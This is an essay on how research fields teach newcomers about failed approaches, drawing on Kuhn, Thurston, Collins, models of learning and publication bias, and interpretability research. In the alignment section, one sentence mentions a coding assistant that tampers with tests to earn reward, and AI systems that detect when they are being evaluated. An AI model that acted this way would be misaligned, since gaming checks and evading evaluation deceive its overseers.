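# How research fields teach newcomers what has failed, and whether AI alignment research does

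## What knowledge of difficulty is and how it is passed on

Knowledge of difficulty means knowing which approaches to a research problem fail, why they fail, and which part of the problem is hard. Researchers get most of it from dead ends, which are approaches that somebody tried seriously and abandoned because they did not work. Newcomers to a field either learn this from their predecessors or spend months or years rediscovering it. Historians, philosophers and sociologists have written about scientific training since at least the 1930s, mostly in physics, chemistry and mathematics. AI alignment research, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, is much younger. It has grown fast and has few experienced mentors, so there is some doubt about whether its newcomers learn what their predecessors found out.

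Such knowledge is hard to observe, even in experts. Minsky (1994), in *Negative Expertise*, argued that much of competence consists in knowing what not to do. AI researchers' "expert systems", programs meant to capture a specialist's knowledge, consisted almost entirely of positive rules of the form "if X happens, do Y". Minsky thought that good problem-solvers stand out by making few useless attempts before they succeed, because experience has removed most of the bad options before the search begins. Options that never come up leave no trace in behaviour, so a student can watch an expert for a month without seeing this knowledge. Minsky offered no data, and he conceded that the amount of negative knowledge is hard to measure for the same reason.

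### Verdict, reason and obstacle

A newcomer can learn three things from a failed approach: the verdict (that it failed), the reason (why it failed), and the obstacle (the feature of the problem that any new approach will have to overcome). The verdict is the shortest and easiest to pass on, but it is of little use alone.

The P versus NP problem in computer science, for example, asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. It dates from 1971, and *AI and P vs NP problem* (The News International, 28 November 2026) described it as still unsolved. Most experts expect the answer to be no. One natural way to try to prove that is diagonalization, which means constructing a problem that every fast algorithm gets wrong on at least one input. A student who hears only that diagonalization has failed here can't tell whether the earlier attempts were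 clumsy and a cleverer one is worth a year's work, or whether every variant would fail.

In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay showed why standard diagonalization cannot settle whether P equals NP. A standard diagonalization proof still holds if every computer in it gets access to an "oracle", an imaginary device that answers some fixed kind of question in one step. But P equals NP under some oracles and differs from NP under others, so an argument that works under all of them cannot settle the question. A successful proof must therefore rely on some fact about computation that stops being true when an oracle is present. A student who knows this can check a new idea against it before spending a year on it.

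Theorems of this kind, which rule out a whole class of methods for a given problem, are called barrier theorems. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026), lists two more for P versus NP. One, from 1994, covers most of the known strategies for proving that small circuits cannot solve a problem. The other, from 2008, extends the 1975 result to methods that add algebraic techniques. According to the same report, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow advised would-be solvers in June 2026 to start with a far easier claim, that one standard NP problem has no quadratic-time algorithm, and joked that they would not succeed there either. Newcomers can learn from the joke that existing methods fail long before they reach the full question.

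Most fields never get a theorem that explains why an approach fails. In experimental work, the explanation is usually a diagnosis somebody made from a handful of cases, and people can repeat it for years without checking it.

### Textbooks

Newcomers learn about failures mainly from textbooks, lore, mentors and published negative results. Textbooks reach the most people and outlast those who wrote them. But they mostly cover successes, and Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that this follows from their purpose.

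According to Kuhn, scientists spend most of their time on "normal science", solving puzzles within a shared framework that he called a paradigm. Occasionally a revolution replaces the framework, and the textbooks have to be rewritten. The new textbooks include only the past work that can be presented as contributing to present problems. They leave out the discarded attempts and the fact that earlier scientists were often asking different questions. Kuhn did not object to this as a way of teaching, because students need to learn quickly what scientists in the field currently think they know. But he complained that it leaves students believing that science grows by steadily adding one discovery to another.

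Chemistry textbooks credit Robert Boyle, in the seventeenth century, with the definition of a chemical element. According to Kuhn, Boyle was paraphrasing a traditional notion, and only to argue that elements do not exist. Students have therefore been taught an argument against elements as if it were a discovery about them. In another of Kuhn's examples, chemists who explained burning by the release of a substance called phlogiston also had an explanation of why metals are so alike. When Lavoisier's theory displaced theirs, chemists stopped asking why metals are alike, and returned to such questions only in the twentieth century.

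Kuhn relied on selected examples rather than counts, and historians have since challenged him. Badino and Navarro (2013), in *Pedagogy and Research*, suspect that he generalised from his own training in theoretical physics to all sciences and periods. Kaiser (2013), in *Textbooks and the Emergence of a Conceptual Trajectory*, calls his assessment "at-once exaggerated and dismissive" and points to the early textbooks of quantum theory, written while physicists still disagreed about the basics. George Birtwistle's books of 1926 and 1928 and Paul Dirac's of 1930 all grew out of courses at Cambridge, often given in the same semester, yet they differ so widely that they were clearly not summaries of a finished revolution.

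But Kaiser also suggests that such books helped narrow the range of competing approaches, which would make textbook writers some of the people who discarded them. Ludwik Fleck, a physician and philosopher whose 1935 book influenced Kuhn, had already made a similar point. In a passage that Badino and Navarro quote, Fleck compares a scientific handbook to a mosaic whose plan of selection decides which methods count and which scientists are forgotten. So the historians' correction is mainly about when people write textbooks and how the books affect research. It gives no strong reason to expect textbooks to explain to students why the losing approaches lost. Barrier theorems are the exception, because a textbook can state and prove one like any other result, and textbooks on computational complexity do teach the one from 1975.

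### Lore

Lore is what experienced members of a field believe and tell each other but have not written up with reasons. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, the geometer William Thurston (1994) described how much of his own subject existed as lore. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he found that many accepted results had no known written source, and that insiders knew some published theorems to be false. Someone relying only on the journals would have been wrong about both. When Thurston doubted a claim, he could ask, and people either gave him an argument or sent him to someone who had one. Lore can also be passed on quickly. By his estimate, two specialists can often exchange the idea of a proof in minutes, while the same proof takes an hour as a talk and 15 or 20 pages as a paper.

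Passing on knowledge of difficulty through personal contact works as long as the group stays together and newcomers can reach it. Thurston noticed that people who arrive later, and learn the subject more from its papers, read those papers more literally than their writers intended. He also noticed that formal machinery gradually replaces the original ways of thinking.

His own first subject, the theory of foliations, fared worse. He proved several major theorems in quick succession, and within a couple of years mathematicians were advising each other to stay away because Thurston was "cleaning it out". Graduate students stopped entering the field. Thurston thought the advice was mistaken, since many approachable questions remained. He blamed his own papers, which assumed background knowledge that nobody had written down, and a credit system that left too little for others to gain. By the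 time of the essay, he believed that few people still understood the subject as it had stood when he worked on it. The lore was that nothing was left to do, and it came with no reason that a student could check. This account is Thurston's own recollection, and he had a stake in it.

Thurston was replying to an article by Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who rejected his view in *Response to Comments on "Theoretical Mathematics"* (1994). They insisted that "the written documents really are primary" and warned that a mathematician of such extraordinary power should be careful about generalizing from his own experience to the needs of others. They have a point about theorems, and Thurston allowed that in more algebraic fields the documents come closer to conveying the subject. But their point does not extend to dead ends, because usually nobody has written them down.

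### Mentors

Experienced researchers cannot put some of what they know into words. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, called this tacit knowledge and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". He held that scientific inquiry depends on personal insight and experience that scientists cannot fully spell out, however well they know the procedures. People acquire tacit knowledge by working alongside somebody who has it, a process that the sociologist Harry Collins later studied in laboratories.

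A mentor can look at a student's plan, say that it will not work, and be right without being able to say why. No other channel tailors the warning so closely to the student's project. If Minsky is right, though, the student learns about a dead end mostly by proposing it, because the student cannot see the mentor avoiding it. This takes a lot of conversation, which a mentor can have with only a few students at a time. Students also pick up their mentors' prejudices this way, and when no reason is given, they cannot tell a prejudice from good judgment.

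Part of this knowledge can be written down, but readers may need a lot of work to follow it. When Thurston turned to three-dimensional spaces, he wrote course notes that tried to convey how he really thought, and he eventually mailed them to about 1,200 people. Readers told him the notes were inspiring, and that their seminar had just spent three weeks working out the details of one section.

### Published negative results

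A negative result is a finding that an approach, effect or method did not work as hoped. Once it is published, other researchers can read the set-up and judge whether the reason for the failure still applies. A method that failed for lack of data or computing power may work ten years later, but researchers can only see that if the conditions were recorded.

Few failures are written up and published, because researchers prefer to move on and journals prefer successes. Many finished studies end up in the "file drawer", the usual name for unpublished work, most of it with negative results. Attempts that researchers abandon halfway don't get even that far. The negative results that are published tend to be narrow. A paper may show that one method did worse than a simpler one on two datasets, but leave readers to guess what the obstacle was.

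Some groups publish in a form halfway between lore and a paper. The interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic posts short *Circuits Updates*. In the October 2026 issue (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026), the team says some items are minor points it will probably never write a paper about, and asks readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. The format suits dead ends well, although the only new item that month was a success, an improved tool.

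### Alignment research and interpretability

Developers train a modern AI system's neural network by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. A system can score well while doing something other than what they wanted. For example, a coding assistant rewarded when its program passes tests may learn to tamper with the tests. The problem gets harder as systems become more capable, because their work is harder for people to check and some systems can detect when they are being evaluated.

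AI alignment research has no agreed starting date. The mathematician Norbert Wiener described the basic worry in 1960. A small circle around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky took it up in the early 2000s, and machine-learning researchers joined in larger numbers from about 2016, the year the agenda-setting paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared. Nearly all of this history falls within one working life, so most of the people who tried the early approaches that failed are still around to ask. Researchers now work in AI companies, universities, non-profit organisations and a few government institutes. Anthropic's *Alignment* page, for example, describes a team that develops training methods, tests whether models stay honest and harmless across many situations, and studies unexpected behaviour.

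Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network when it produces an output. Many alignment researchers work on it, hoping to detect bad behaviour that the output alone does not reveal. Two leading teams have recently changed their priorities. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's team has moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards problems of direct practical use. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of these networks completely. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team now favours work likely to help safety at once or within 6 to 18 months, partly because models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Researchers who join the field in 2027 will find a research programme that their predecessors have partly set aside, and will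 need to know why.

A field can be wrong about why an approach failed, as an older change of course in interpretability research may show. A network consists of layers of simple units called neurons, and early researchers tried to read networks one neuron at a time. They found neurons that seemed to respond to several unrelated things, the most famous of which responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, called superposition, was that a network that runs short of neurons represents unrelated concepts in the same ones. Many researchers therefore gave up on single neurons and trained a second model to separate the concepts in the first. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, now argues that the field, himself included, misread the evidence. Much of that evidence came from one image network, and he attributes its mixed neurons to flaws in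 its architecture, made worse by weak tools. With ordinary architectural improvements, and the same model size and training data, he finds that 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. If he is right, newcomers were taught for years that reading single neurons doesn't work, and were given the wrong reason for it.

### When knowledge counts as lost

Researchers often return to old ideas, and much of the time they are right to. Knowledge of difficulty is lost when people repeat an approach without knowing that it failed before, or when nobody can find out why it failed. Deliberately retrying an approach under changed conditions does not count as losing that knowledge.

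The return to single neurons is a retry of that kind. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, begin with the three objections that drove researchers away: one neuron often fires on unrelated inputs, the representation of a concept can change from layer to layer, and facts seem to be spread over many neurons. They then test each objection with a changed method, examining both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled.

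The question is still open. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each piece of text to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them, and the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. Whoever turns out to be right, the old objections are on record and people are arguing with them, so nothing has been lost in the sense used here.

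The test is harder to apply when the record is thinner. Two similar papers ten years apart do not prove that knowledge was lost, even if the later one never cites the earlier, because its authors may have known about the failure from lore and had reasons to try again. Proving loss requires evidence of what they knew, such as their own testimony or a reviewer's letter telling them about the earlier attempt.

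## Mathematical models of sharing failure

Economists, philosophers and anthropologists have built models of communities whose members learn from one another. Each is a set of simple rules about who learns what from whom, and is useful for working out what would follow if those rules held. Several of the models apply to dead ends, and their results differ on whether a community always gains by sharing its failures. Calculating how many experienced people a growing field has takes only some arithmetic.

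### How growth thins out experience

Everyone with five years' experience in a field was in it five years ago. If the field has grown since then, they make up a smaller share of it, even if none of them has left.

Suppose that the field grows by a fraction g each year, and that a fraction d of its members leave each year. T years ago, its size was 1/(1 + g)^T of its present size. Of its members at that time, a fraction (1 − d)^T remain. The share of people with at least T years' experience is therefore:

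((1 − d) / (1 + g))^T

A field that doubles every three years grows by about 26 percent a year (g = 0.26) and becomes 3.2 times as large in five years. If nobody leaves, about 31 percent of its members have at least five years' experience. If 10 percent leave each year (d = 0.10), the share is about 19 percent. There are then more than four newer members for each experienced one, or nearly nine for each supervisor if only half of the experienced members supervise anyone.

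In a field that doubles every year (g = 1), only one person in 32 has five years' experience if nobody leaves, and about one in 54 if 10 percent leave each year.

| Growth per year | At least 5 years, nobody leaves | At least 5 years, 10% leave each year | At least 10 years, 10% leave each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 86% | 51% | 26% |
| 26% | 31% | 19% | 3.5% |
| 100% | 3.1% | 1.8% | 0.03% |

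The last column matters for approaches that failed long ago. If researchers abandoned an approach ten years ago, a newcomer to the field that doubles every three years has to find one of the 3.5 percent who were in the field then. The shortage depends on the field's growth rate, not its size. If growth stops and nobody leaves, everyone will have at least five years' experience five years later.

The formula holds only if growth has been steady for at least T years, beginners and veterans leave at the same rate, and every newcomer starts with no relevant knowledge. If beginners leave more often than veterans, as seems likely in many fields, the experienced share is higher than the formula gives. Someone who moves in from a neighbouring field may bring relevant knowledge, but a researcher may also spend five years on one topic and learn nothing about the dead ends of another. The growth rates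 here are illustrative and were not measured in alignment research.

### Learning from the best teacher

A low share of veterans would matter less if everyone could learn from the best of them. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, the anthropologist Henrich (2004) modelled a community in which everyone can, to explain why the Aboriginal people of Tasmania had such a simple toolkit. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians used about 24 kinds of tool, while people 200 kilometres to the north had almost all of those and hundreds more. Henrich argued that isolation could have caused the decline by shrinking the group of people who learned from each other.

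In his model, each learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most copies turn out worse than the original, but a few learners end up better than their teacher through luck or experiment. From one generation to the next, average skill changes by:

−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

α is how far the most likely copy falls short of the teacher's skill, so it is large for skills that are hard to learn. β is the spread of the results, and is large when learners draw very different lessons from watching the same person. ln N is the natural logarithm of N, the number of people in the group. The 0.577 is Euler's constant, which comes from the lopsided bell curve that Henrich chose for the results. He tried another curve and got the same general pattern.

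On average, the most skilled of N people exceeds the group's average by β ln N, so learners who copy that person start from a higher level. They then lose an average of α − 0.577β in copying. Skill rises over the generations if the gain exceeds the loss, which happens when N is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577). The group needs about 620 people if α is seven times β, and about 1,670 if α is eight times β.

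When a group shrinks, it therefore loses its hardest skills first and may keep improving the easy ones. Henrich thought this fitted the archaeological record, in which Tasmanian stone tools became somewhat finer while bone tools disappeared. He also pointed out that when someone in a small group reinvents a lost skill, the next learners may lose it again. If that applies to research, people in a field could rediscover the same dead end several times without the knowledge lasting.

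A large group helps only because learners can find and copy its most skilled member. Henrich explained this with a learner who has only one possible teacher. On average, that teacher has average skill and the learner's copy is worse, so the group's skill declines. With two teachers, the learner can copy the better one, and each additional choice helps a little. In a field of 1,000 people where every newcomer learns from the best, the positive term in the formula is about 7.5β. If each newcomer can choose among only five people, it is roughly 2.2β, however large the field is.

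Fast growth adds people, some of whom will be exceptionally good, but it also leaves fewer experienced people per newcomer. Written explanations of failure could help by letting distant readers learn from the best-informed person and by reducing what gets lost in copying. Thurston's mailed course notes were an attempt to do both.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, challenged the assumption that everyone copies the most skilled person. Henrich had called this assumption cautious because if skills decline even when learners choose the best teachers, they will surely decline when learners choose worse ones. But in Vaesen's simulations, group size made no difference when learners copied the most common behaviour or only their own parent. When learners copied people at random, group size mattered only within a certain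 range. Studies of small societies suggest that children learn mostly from their parents. Vaesen and colleagues added that people can make up for the loss of a gifted teacher by practising more.

They also disputed the history. By their account, bone points are the only type of artefact the Tasmanians are known to have given up. Making one took a few simple steps, such as breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. The Tasmanians kept making woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes, which are harder to make. If that is right, the Tasmanians did not lose their hardest skills first, and the model's best-known example doesn't fit it.

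Vaesen and colleagues then looked at eight studies that tested group size against at least one other explanation of why some societies have more complex tools. Six found no effect of size. One of the two that found an effect was by some of the same researchers. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) compared 40 farming and herding groups and found richer and more complex toolkits in the larger ones. But larger societies also have more specialists, who have more time to practise, and this alone could explain the finding. The definition of complexity matters too. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) replaced the usual definition with one by Herbert Simon, based on how much the parts of a thing depend on each other, and found a much smaller role for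 population.

The criticism of the assumption that learners copy the best also applies to research, where students learn much of their craft from their own supervisor, good or bad. Only Henrich's reasoning about a learner's choice of teachers still holds. If few newcomers can reach the people who know most, a field's size is a poor guide to what newcomers learn.

### When negative results go unpublished

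Newcomers who cannot reach an expert can still read the literature. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) models what readers come to believe when journals publish positive results more readily than negative ones. The model bears directly on how fields forget failures, because a false claim that a method works can lead newcomers to pursue a method that fails.

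Researchers in the model repeatedly test a single claim. Tests sometimes come out positive when the claim is false, or negative when it is true. All the positive results appear in print, but only a fraction of the negative ones do. Readers know the error rates and update their belief by Bayes' rule after each paper, but they don't allow for the missing studies. Testing stops when readers are nearly certain either way, for example when they think the claim is 99.9 percent or 0.1 percent likely to be true.

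Suppose that false claims pass 5 percent of tests and true claims fail 40 percent. A false claim tested 100 times then gets about 5 positive results and 95 negative ones. To a reader, each positive result offsets nearly three negative ones, because false claims seldom pass a test while true claims often fail one. The 5 positive results therefore offset about 14 negative ones. If journals print every positive result but only a tenth of the negative ones, readers see 9 or 10 negative results and become more confident in the false claim. If journals print a fifth of the negative results, readers see 19 and become less confident.

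Published evidence for and against a false claim balances on average when negative results are about 15 percent as likely to be published as positive ones, but chance can still lead to the claim's acceptance when that figure is somewhat higher. Nissen and colleagues included chance in their calculation and found that, with these error rates and the strict standard of evidence, a false claim is likely to become accepted unless the figure is at least 20 percent. This threshold rises when tests are less reliable, so it isn't a general rule for science.

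Real publication rates can fall below that level. Nissen and colleagues cite a 2008 analysis of 74 antidepressant studies registered with the US drug regulator. Of the 38 positive studies, 37 were published as positive. Of the 24 negative studies, only 3 were published as negative, and another 5 were published in a way that made them look positive.

Demanding stronger evidence before accepting a claim may not help. Under a stricter standard, readers wait for more papers, so luck matters less and the average direction of the evidence matters more. If the average paper makes a false claim seem more likely, more papers only make readers surer of it. With a false-positive rate of 25 percent and few negative results published, stricter standards increased the number of false claims accepted.

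If researchers try many analyses and report the one that worked, their false-positive rate may be 25 percent while their readers assume 5 percent. Some false claims then become accepted even if journals print every negative result. In some fields, negative results become easier to publish as a claim gains acceptance, because they are then more surprising, and this makes false claims less likely to become accepted. But Nissen and colleagues say that, in their experience, corrections and negative results rarely appear in journals as prestigious as those that published the original claim.

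Nissen and colleagues found no case in which holding back negative results helped. An earlier model by Richard McElreath and Paul Smaldino had found some advantages in selective publication. Nissen and colleagues accept one of these, that researchers waste less time on questions whose answer is already fairly clear. They are sceptical of the others because readers in the earlier model look only at the number of positive results minus the number of negative ones. Three positive and four negative results count the same as a single negative result. But if false positives are rare and false negatives common, three positive results are strong evidence that the claim is true. Seeing less of the literature may help someone who reads it this crudely, but it only saves a careful reader time.

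The model describes minor claims that a field settles after one or two dozen studies. Researchers may also lose interest in a false claim before anyone accepts it, or notice that it conflicts with what else they know. Either would make the real problem smaller than in the model.

### Firms that hide their dead ends

Researchers in Nissen's model gain nothing by keeping a failure from their colleagues, but competing firms do, as Akcigit and Liu pointed out in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (2013 discussion paper, published in a journal in 2016). They contrast two cases from mathematics. In the Polymath Project, which Timothy Gowers started on his blog, 27 mathematicians worked openly, posted more than 800 comments, including their mistakes, and solved a hard problem in 37 days. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem in secret for eight years. When referees found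 an error in his proof, he refused to make the flawed version public because he feared someone else would use it to finish first.

The model has two firms and two lines of research, one risky and one safe. The risky line may lead to a valuable product or turn out to be a dead end, while the safe line is certain to yield a smaller prize eventually. The first firm to succeed on a line takes its prize. Both firms start on the risky line because it is worth more on average. If one discovers that the line is a dead end, it says nothing and moves to the safe line, where it has no competition while its rival keeps working on the dead end.

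Secrecy causes waste in two ways. The first is plain duplication, since the rival goes on spending money on a line that the other firm already knows is hopeless. The second is that a firm may abandon a good line too early. A firm that hears nothing from its rival cannot tell whether the rival is still working or has found a dead end and left. It becomes more pessimistic with each month of silence. If m is its initial belief that the risky line is good, and its rival makes discoveries at a rate r, its belief after a time t without any news is:

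m / (1 + (1 − m)rt)

Akcigit and Liu chose numbers loosely based on the drug industry. The initial belief is 17 percent, and the stronger firm makes discoveries at a rate of 0.065 a month. After 36 months of silence, the weaker firm's belief falls to about 6 percent and it gives up on the risky line, even though it is possible that neither firm has found anything wrong with it. If firms had to announce their dead ends, silence would mean only that the rival had found nothing yet, and the weaker firm would carry on.

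With these numbers, the two firms together spend an average of 14.9 years of work on the risky line for each successful drug, compared with 11 years if they share their findings. The cost per drug is $499 million instead of $382 million. The total loss is 12 to 13 percent of what full cooperation would achieve. Nearly all of this loss comes from duplication, though early abandonment would account for more of it if the calculation included patients who wait longer for a drug.

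Even a tiny advantage is enough to keep a firm from reporting a dead end. When Akcigit and Liu set the net value of the safe prize at one dollar, the loss was still $19.3 million, because the firm has no reason to give up that dollar. A small payment can therefore persuade it to report. In Akcigit and Liu's scheme, a neutral body collects money from both firms, and a firm that reports a dead end receives a payment from its rival. In the one-dollar case, payments of 50 and 20 cents would have been enough. The neutral body is necessary because a buyer cannot judge the information without seeing it, and has no reason to pay after seeing it.

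The scheme depends on the generous assumption that a firm can prove it has found a dead end. A laboratory can show that a compound is toxic, and a mathematician can publish an impossibility proof, which Akcigit and Liu compare to a patent on a dead end. A machine-learning team that spent six months failing to make a method work has much weaker evidence, because a rival could reasonably suspect a mistake in the code. The figures come from a worked example with two imaginary firms and do not measure how much duplication occurs in the drug industry.

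### When sharing leads a group to give up

Zollman, a philosopher of science, found a case in which sharing results does harm. In *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (Zollman, 2007), he used a model from two economists to simulate groups of scientists who choose between two options. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine, because the scientists can only learn how good an option is by trying it.

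Suppose doctors have an old drug that works half the time and a new one that works either 50.1 or 49.9 percent of the time. The new drug is in fact better, but the doctors don't know that. In each round, every doctor gives 1,000 patients whichever drug seems better, then learns from the results and from any that colleagues share. The new drug should cure about 501 patients in 1,000, but chance commonly moves that number up or down by about 16. If a doctor who is 52 percent confident in the new drug sees only 485 cures, her confidence drops to 49 percent and she goes back to the old one.

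If the doctors share everything, one unlucky batch of results can turn many of them against the new drug at once. If they all stop using it, they get no more data about it and never find out that they were wrong. If each doctor talks to only two others, those results spread slowly, so someone is more likely to keep using the new drug long enough to produce better evidence. In Zollman's simulations of up to ten scientists, the groups with fewer connections were slower to agree but more often right.

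Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, repeated the simulations over a much wider range of settings, with at least 10,000 runs for each. They compared groups in which everyone shares with everyone to groups arranged in a ring. For ten scientists with 1,000 trials each per round, the ring's advantage fell below 2 percentage points once the better option worked 51 percent of the time, and disappeared at 52.5 percent. The ring also helped larger groups less. With 100 scientists and the original tiny difference between the options, full sharing led to the right answer in 99.12 percent of runs, and the ring in all of them. But the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds to get there, compared with 20 for full sharing.

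Zollman's effect is noticeable in his model only when the group is small, each batch of data is small, and the two options are nearly equal. Rosenstock and colleagues never saw it reverse in this version of the model, but it did reverse in a related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, in which scientists sometimes try the option they think is worse. When they did this often enough, groups that shared everything did better than rings. This advantage also shrank when the better option was easier to recognise.

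Rosenstock and colleagues also thought that sharing less is an odd remedy where good data are already scarce. The group's mistake is to stop testing too soon. It can avoid this while still sharing all its results, either by including some stubborn or exploratory people who keep working on the unpopular option, or by agreeing on how much evidence it needs before dropping anything. But Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that arrangements which keep people working on several approaches can also delay agreement on one that works.

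Zollman's effect is more likely to occur in small, young fields with few experiments than in large ones. If Cammarata is right, interpretability researchers gave up on single neurons in much this way, and those now returning to them correspond to the stubborn scientists in the model.

### Which assumptions decide the answer

Zollman and Nissen reach opposite conclusions about sharing because they make different assumptions about what researchers do after a negative result. In Nissen's model, researchers keep testing a claim until the field is nearly certain, whatever they currently believe, so each additional negative result helps. In Zollman's, a slight loss of confidence is enough to end work on an option, and if that is a mistake, nobody corrects it. Whether a field should worry about sharing its failures too freely therefore depends on whether anyone will keep working on an approach after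 most people have dropped it.

How conclusive a single failure is also matters. In Akcigit and Liu's model, one discovery proves that a line of research is a dead end, so telling the rival can only save money. Barrier theorems are similarly conclusive, but failed experiments usually aren't. A field that passes on only the verdicts of such experiments is more exposed to the problem Zollman described.

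None of these models includes the reasons an approach failed. The people in them pass on a level of skill, or a positive or negative result, and the quality of each option never changes. In real research, a failed approach can become a good one when conditions change. Passing on reasons would probably keep some researchers from giving up on approaches too early and prevent some duplication, but this is a guess, because the models leave reasons out.

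A model also cannot establish that a real field resembles it. Henrich's model, for example, is mathematically sound and seemed to explain the Tasmanian record until Vaesen and colleagues questioned its account of how people there learned and what they had lost. Rosenstock and colleagues regard models like Zollman's as accounts of what might happen, which are worth checking if the result survives changes in the assumptions. By that standard, they trust the findings that a community does better if its members disagree for a while and that who talks to whom matters only when a question is hard.

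Few fields have the data needed to check whether a model fits them. Nissen's threshold, for example, is useful only if we know what share of negative results is published, which requires counting unpublished studies. Researchers could count them for antidepressants because a regulator had a list of the trials.

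## Laboratory observation and interviews

Since the 1970s, sociologists have visited laboratories and asked researchers how they learned to do their work. They can observe what modellers have to assume, such as what a visitor learns and what a host withholds. They have mostly studied how working techniques spread. But a technique that works in one laboratory often fails in the next, and the researchers there have to decide what the failure means.

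### What written instructions leave out

Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, followed the spread of the TEA laser, a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970. It was small and fairly cheap, and someone who had built one before could put together the simplest version in a few days. Collins tried to find every British laboratory that was building one. He found seven by asking each for the names of others, and a questionnaire to every physics department in the country turned up no more. He interviewed the researchers in depth, toured their laboratories, and later interviewed people at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain. A laser suits this kind of study because it either works or doesn't, so anyone can tell whether a laboratory has learned to build one.

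Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that learned to build one did so through visits, phone calls or staff exchanges with a laboratory that already had one. Two people described trying and failing to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser.

Some of the gaps in the written record were deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that scientists publish enough to prove they have done something, but never enough for others to do it too. Even generous hosts left things out because they did not know which details mattered. In an interview for Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gave the example of the laser's heavy capacitor. Someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put it on the bench, making the wire to the top electrode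 too long for the laser to work. Someone who had visited another laboratory would have seen the capacitor held close to the electrode in a metal frame.

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001), a later study, shows how long such a gap can last. Physicists designing gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors made of a material that keeps vibrating for a very long time once struck, a property they measure as Q. For about 20 years, a group at Moscow State University had reported Q values of up to 400 million for sapphire. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to repeat the measurement, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow had got above about 50 million. Collins interviewed scientists in the field and observed the Glasgow group at work that summer.

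In 1998 the Glasgow physicists spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian whom Collins calls Checkhov spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high value. In June 1999 Checkhov came back for another week. The group spent 90 hours in the laboratory and measured a value above 100 million. One of the Glasgow physicists later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

The Glasgow group had been hanging its crystals from steel piano wire. Checkhov used fine silk thread, which he sometimes greased by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. Only some people had the right skin for this, and the group began to record in its notebooks whose grease was on the thread. He also used a much shorter thread and accepted a poorer vacuum in trial runs, which let him make more attempts in a day. A book by the Moscow group had already recommended a film of fat, such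 as pork fat, and included a drawing of a crystal on a very short thread. But Collins points out that readers could easily take the drawing as a rough diagram, and that no vocabulary exists for the right amount of grease.

Other groups could also succeed without working alongside the Russians. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported that it had reproduced the result independently, using tungsten wire. The Russians had found their methods by trial and error, and others could do the same if they were willing to spend the time.

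### Learning how hard a task is

The leader of the Glasgow group told Collins that they had learned patience most of all. They used to be tempted to accept a reading as the true value if several runs in a morning agreed. Checkhov would go on for days, changing the set-up by tiny amounts, before he believed it. Mistakes in this experiment tend to make the reading too low, because a crystal can lose energy in many ways and gain it in very few. A low reading is therefore weak evidence about the crystal until someone has spent a long time trying to raise it.

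Knowledge of difficulty here means knowing how many failures to expect before a success. A group without it will misread its own results. After the 1998 visits, the Glasgow physicists spent three weeks on a crystal Checkhov had left them. They tried 20 ways of suspending it and never got above about 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked his notebooks and replied that this crystal was not as good as he had said. Collins remarks that in research on the paranormal, such a sequence would almost count as disproof. But the Glasgow group had watched Checkhov work and still believed him. They behaved like the stubborn scientists in Zollman's model, who keep testing an option after bad results. They were right, but the same trust would have kept them going if the Russians had been wrong.

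Collins suggested that scientists should report how hard an experiment was. A paper might say that the first success took 17 months and about 165 attempts, and that a new sample now takes about seven attempts. Readers who cannot visit the laboratory would then know how long to persevere. He conceded that the present conventions of scientific writing would make admitting such difficulties look like weakness.

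Researchers can also pass on mistaken ideas about which part of a task is hard. One of the laboratories in the laser study supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that builders had to machine them very accurately. One laboratory tried to do so and could not. Meanwhile, another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. Collins estimated that the lack of contact had wasted perhaps six months and £2,000. The laser's inventors had faced a bigger error of this kind. People had wrongly assured them, in writing and in person, that the principle could not possibly work, without explaining why.

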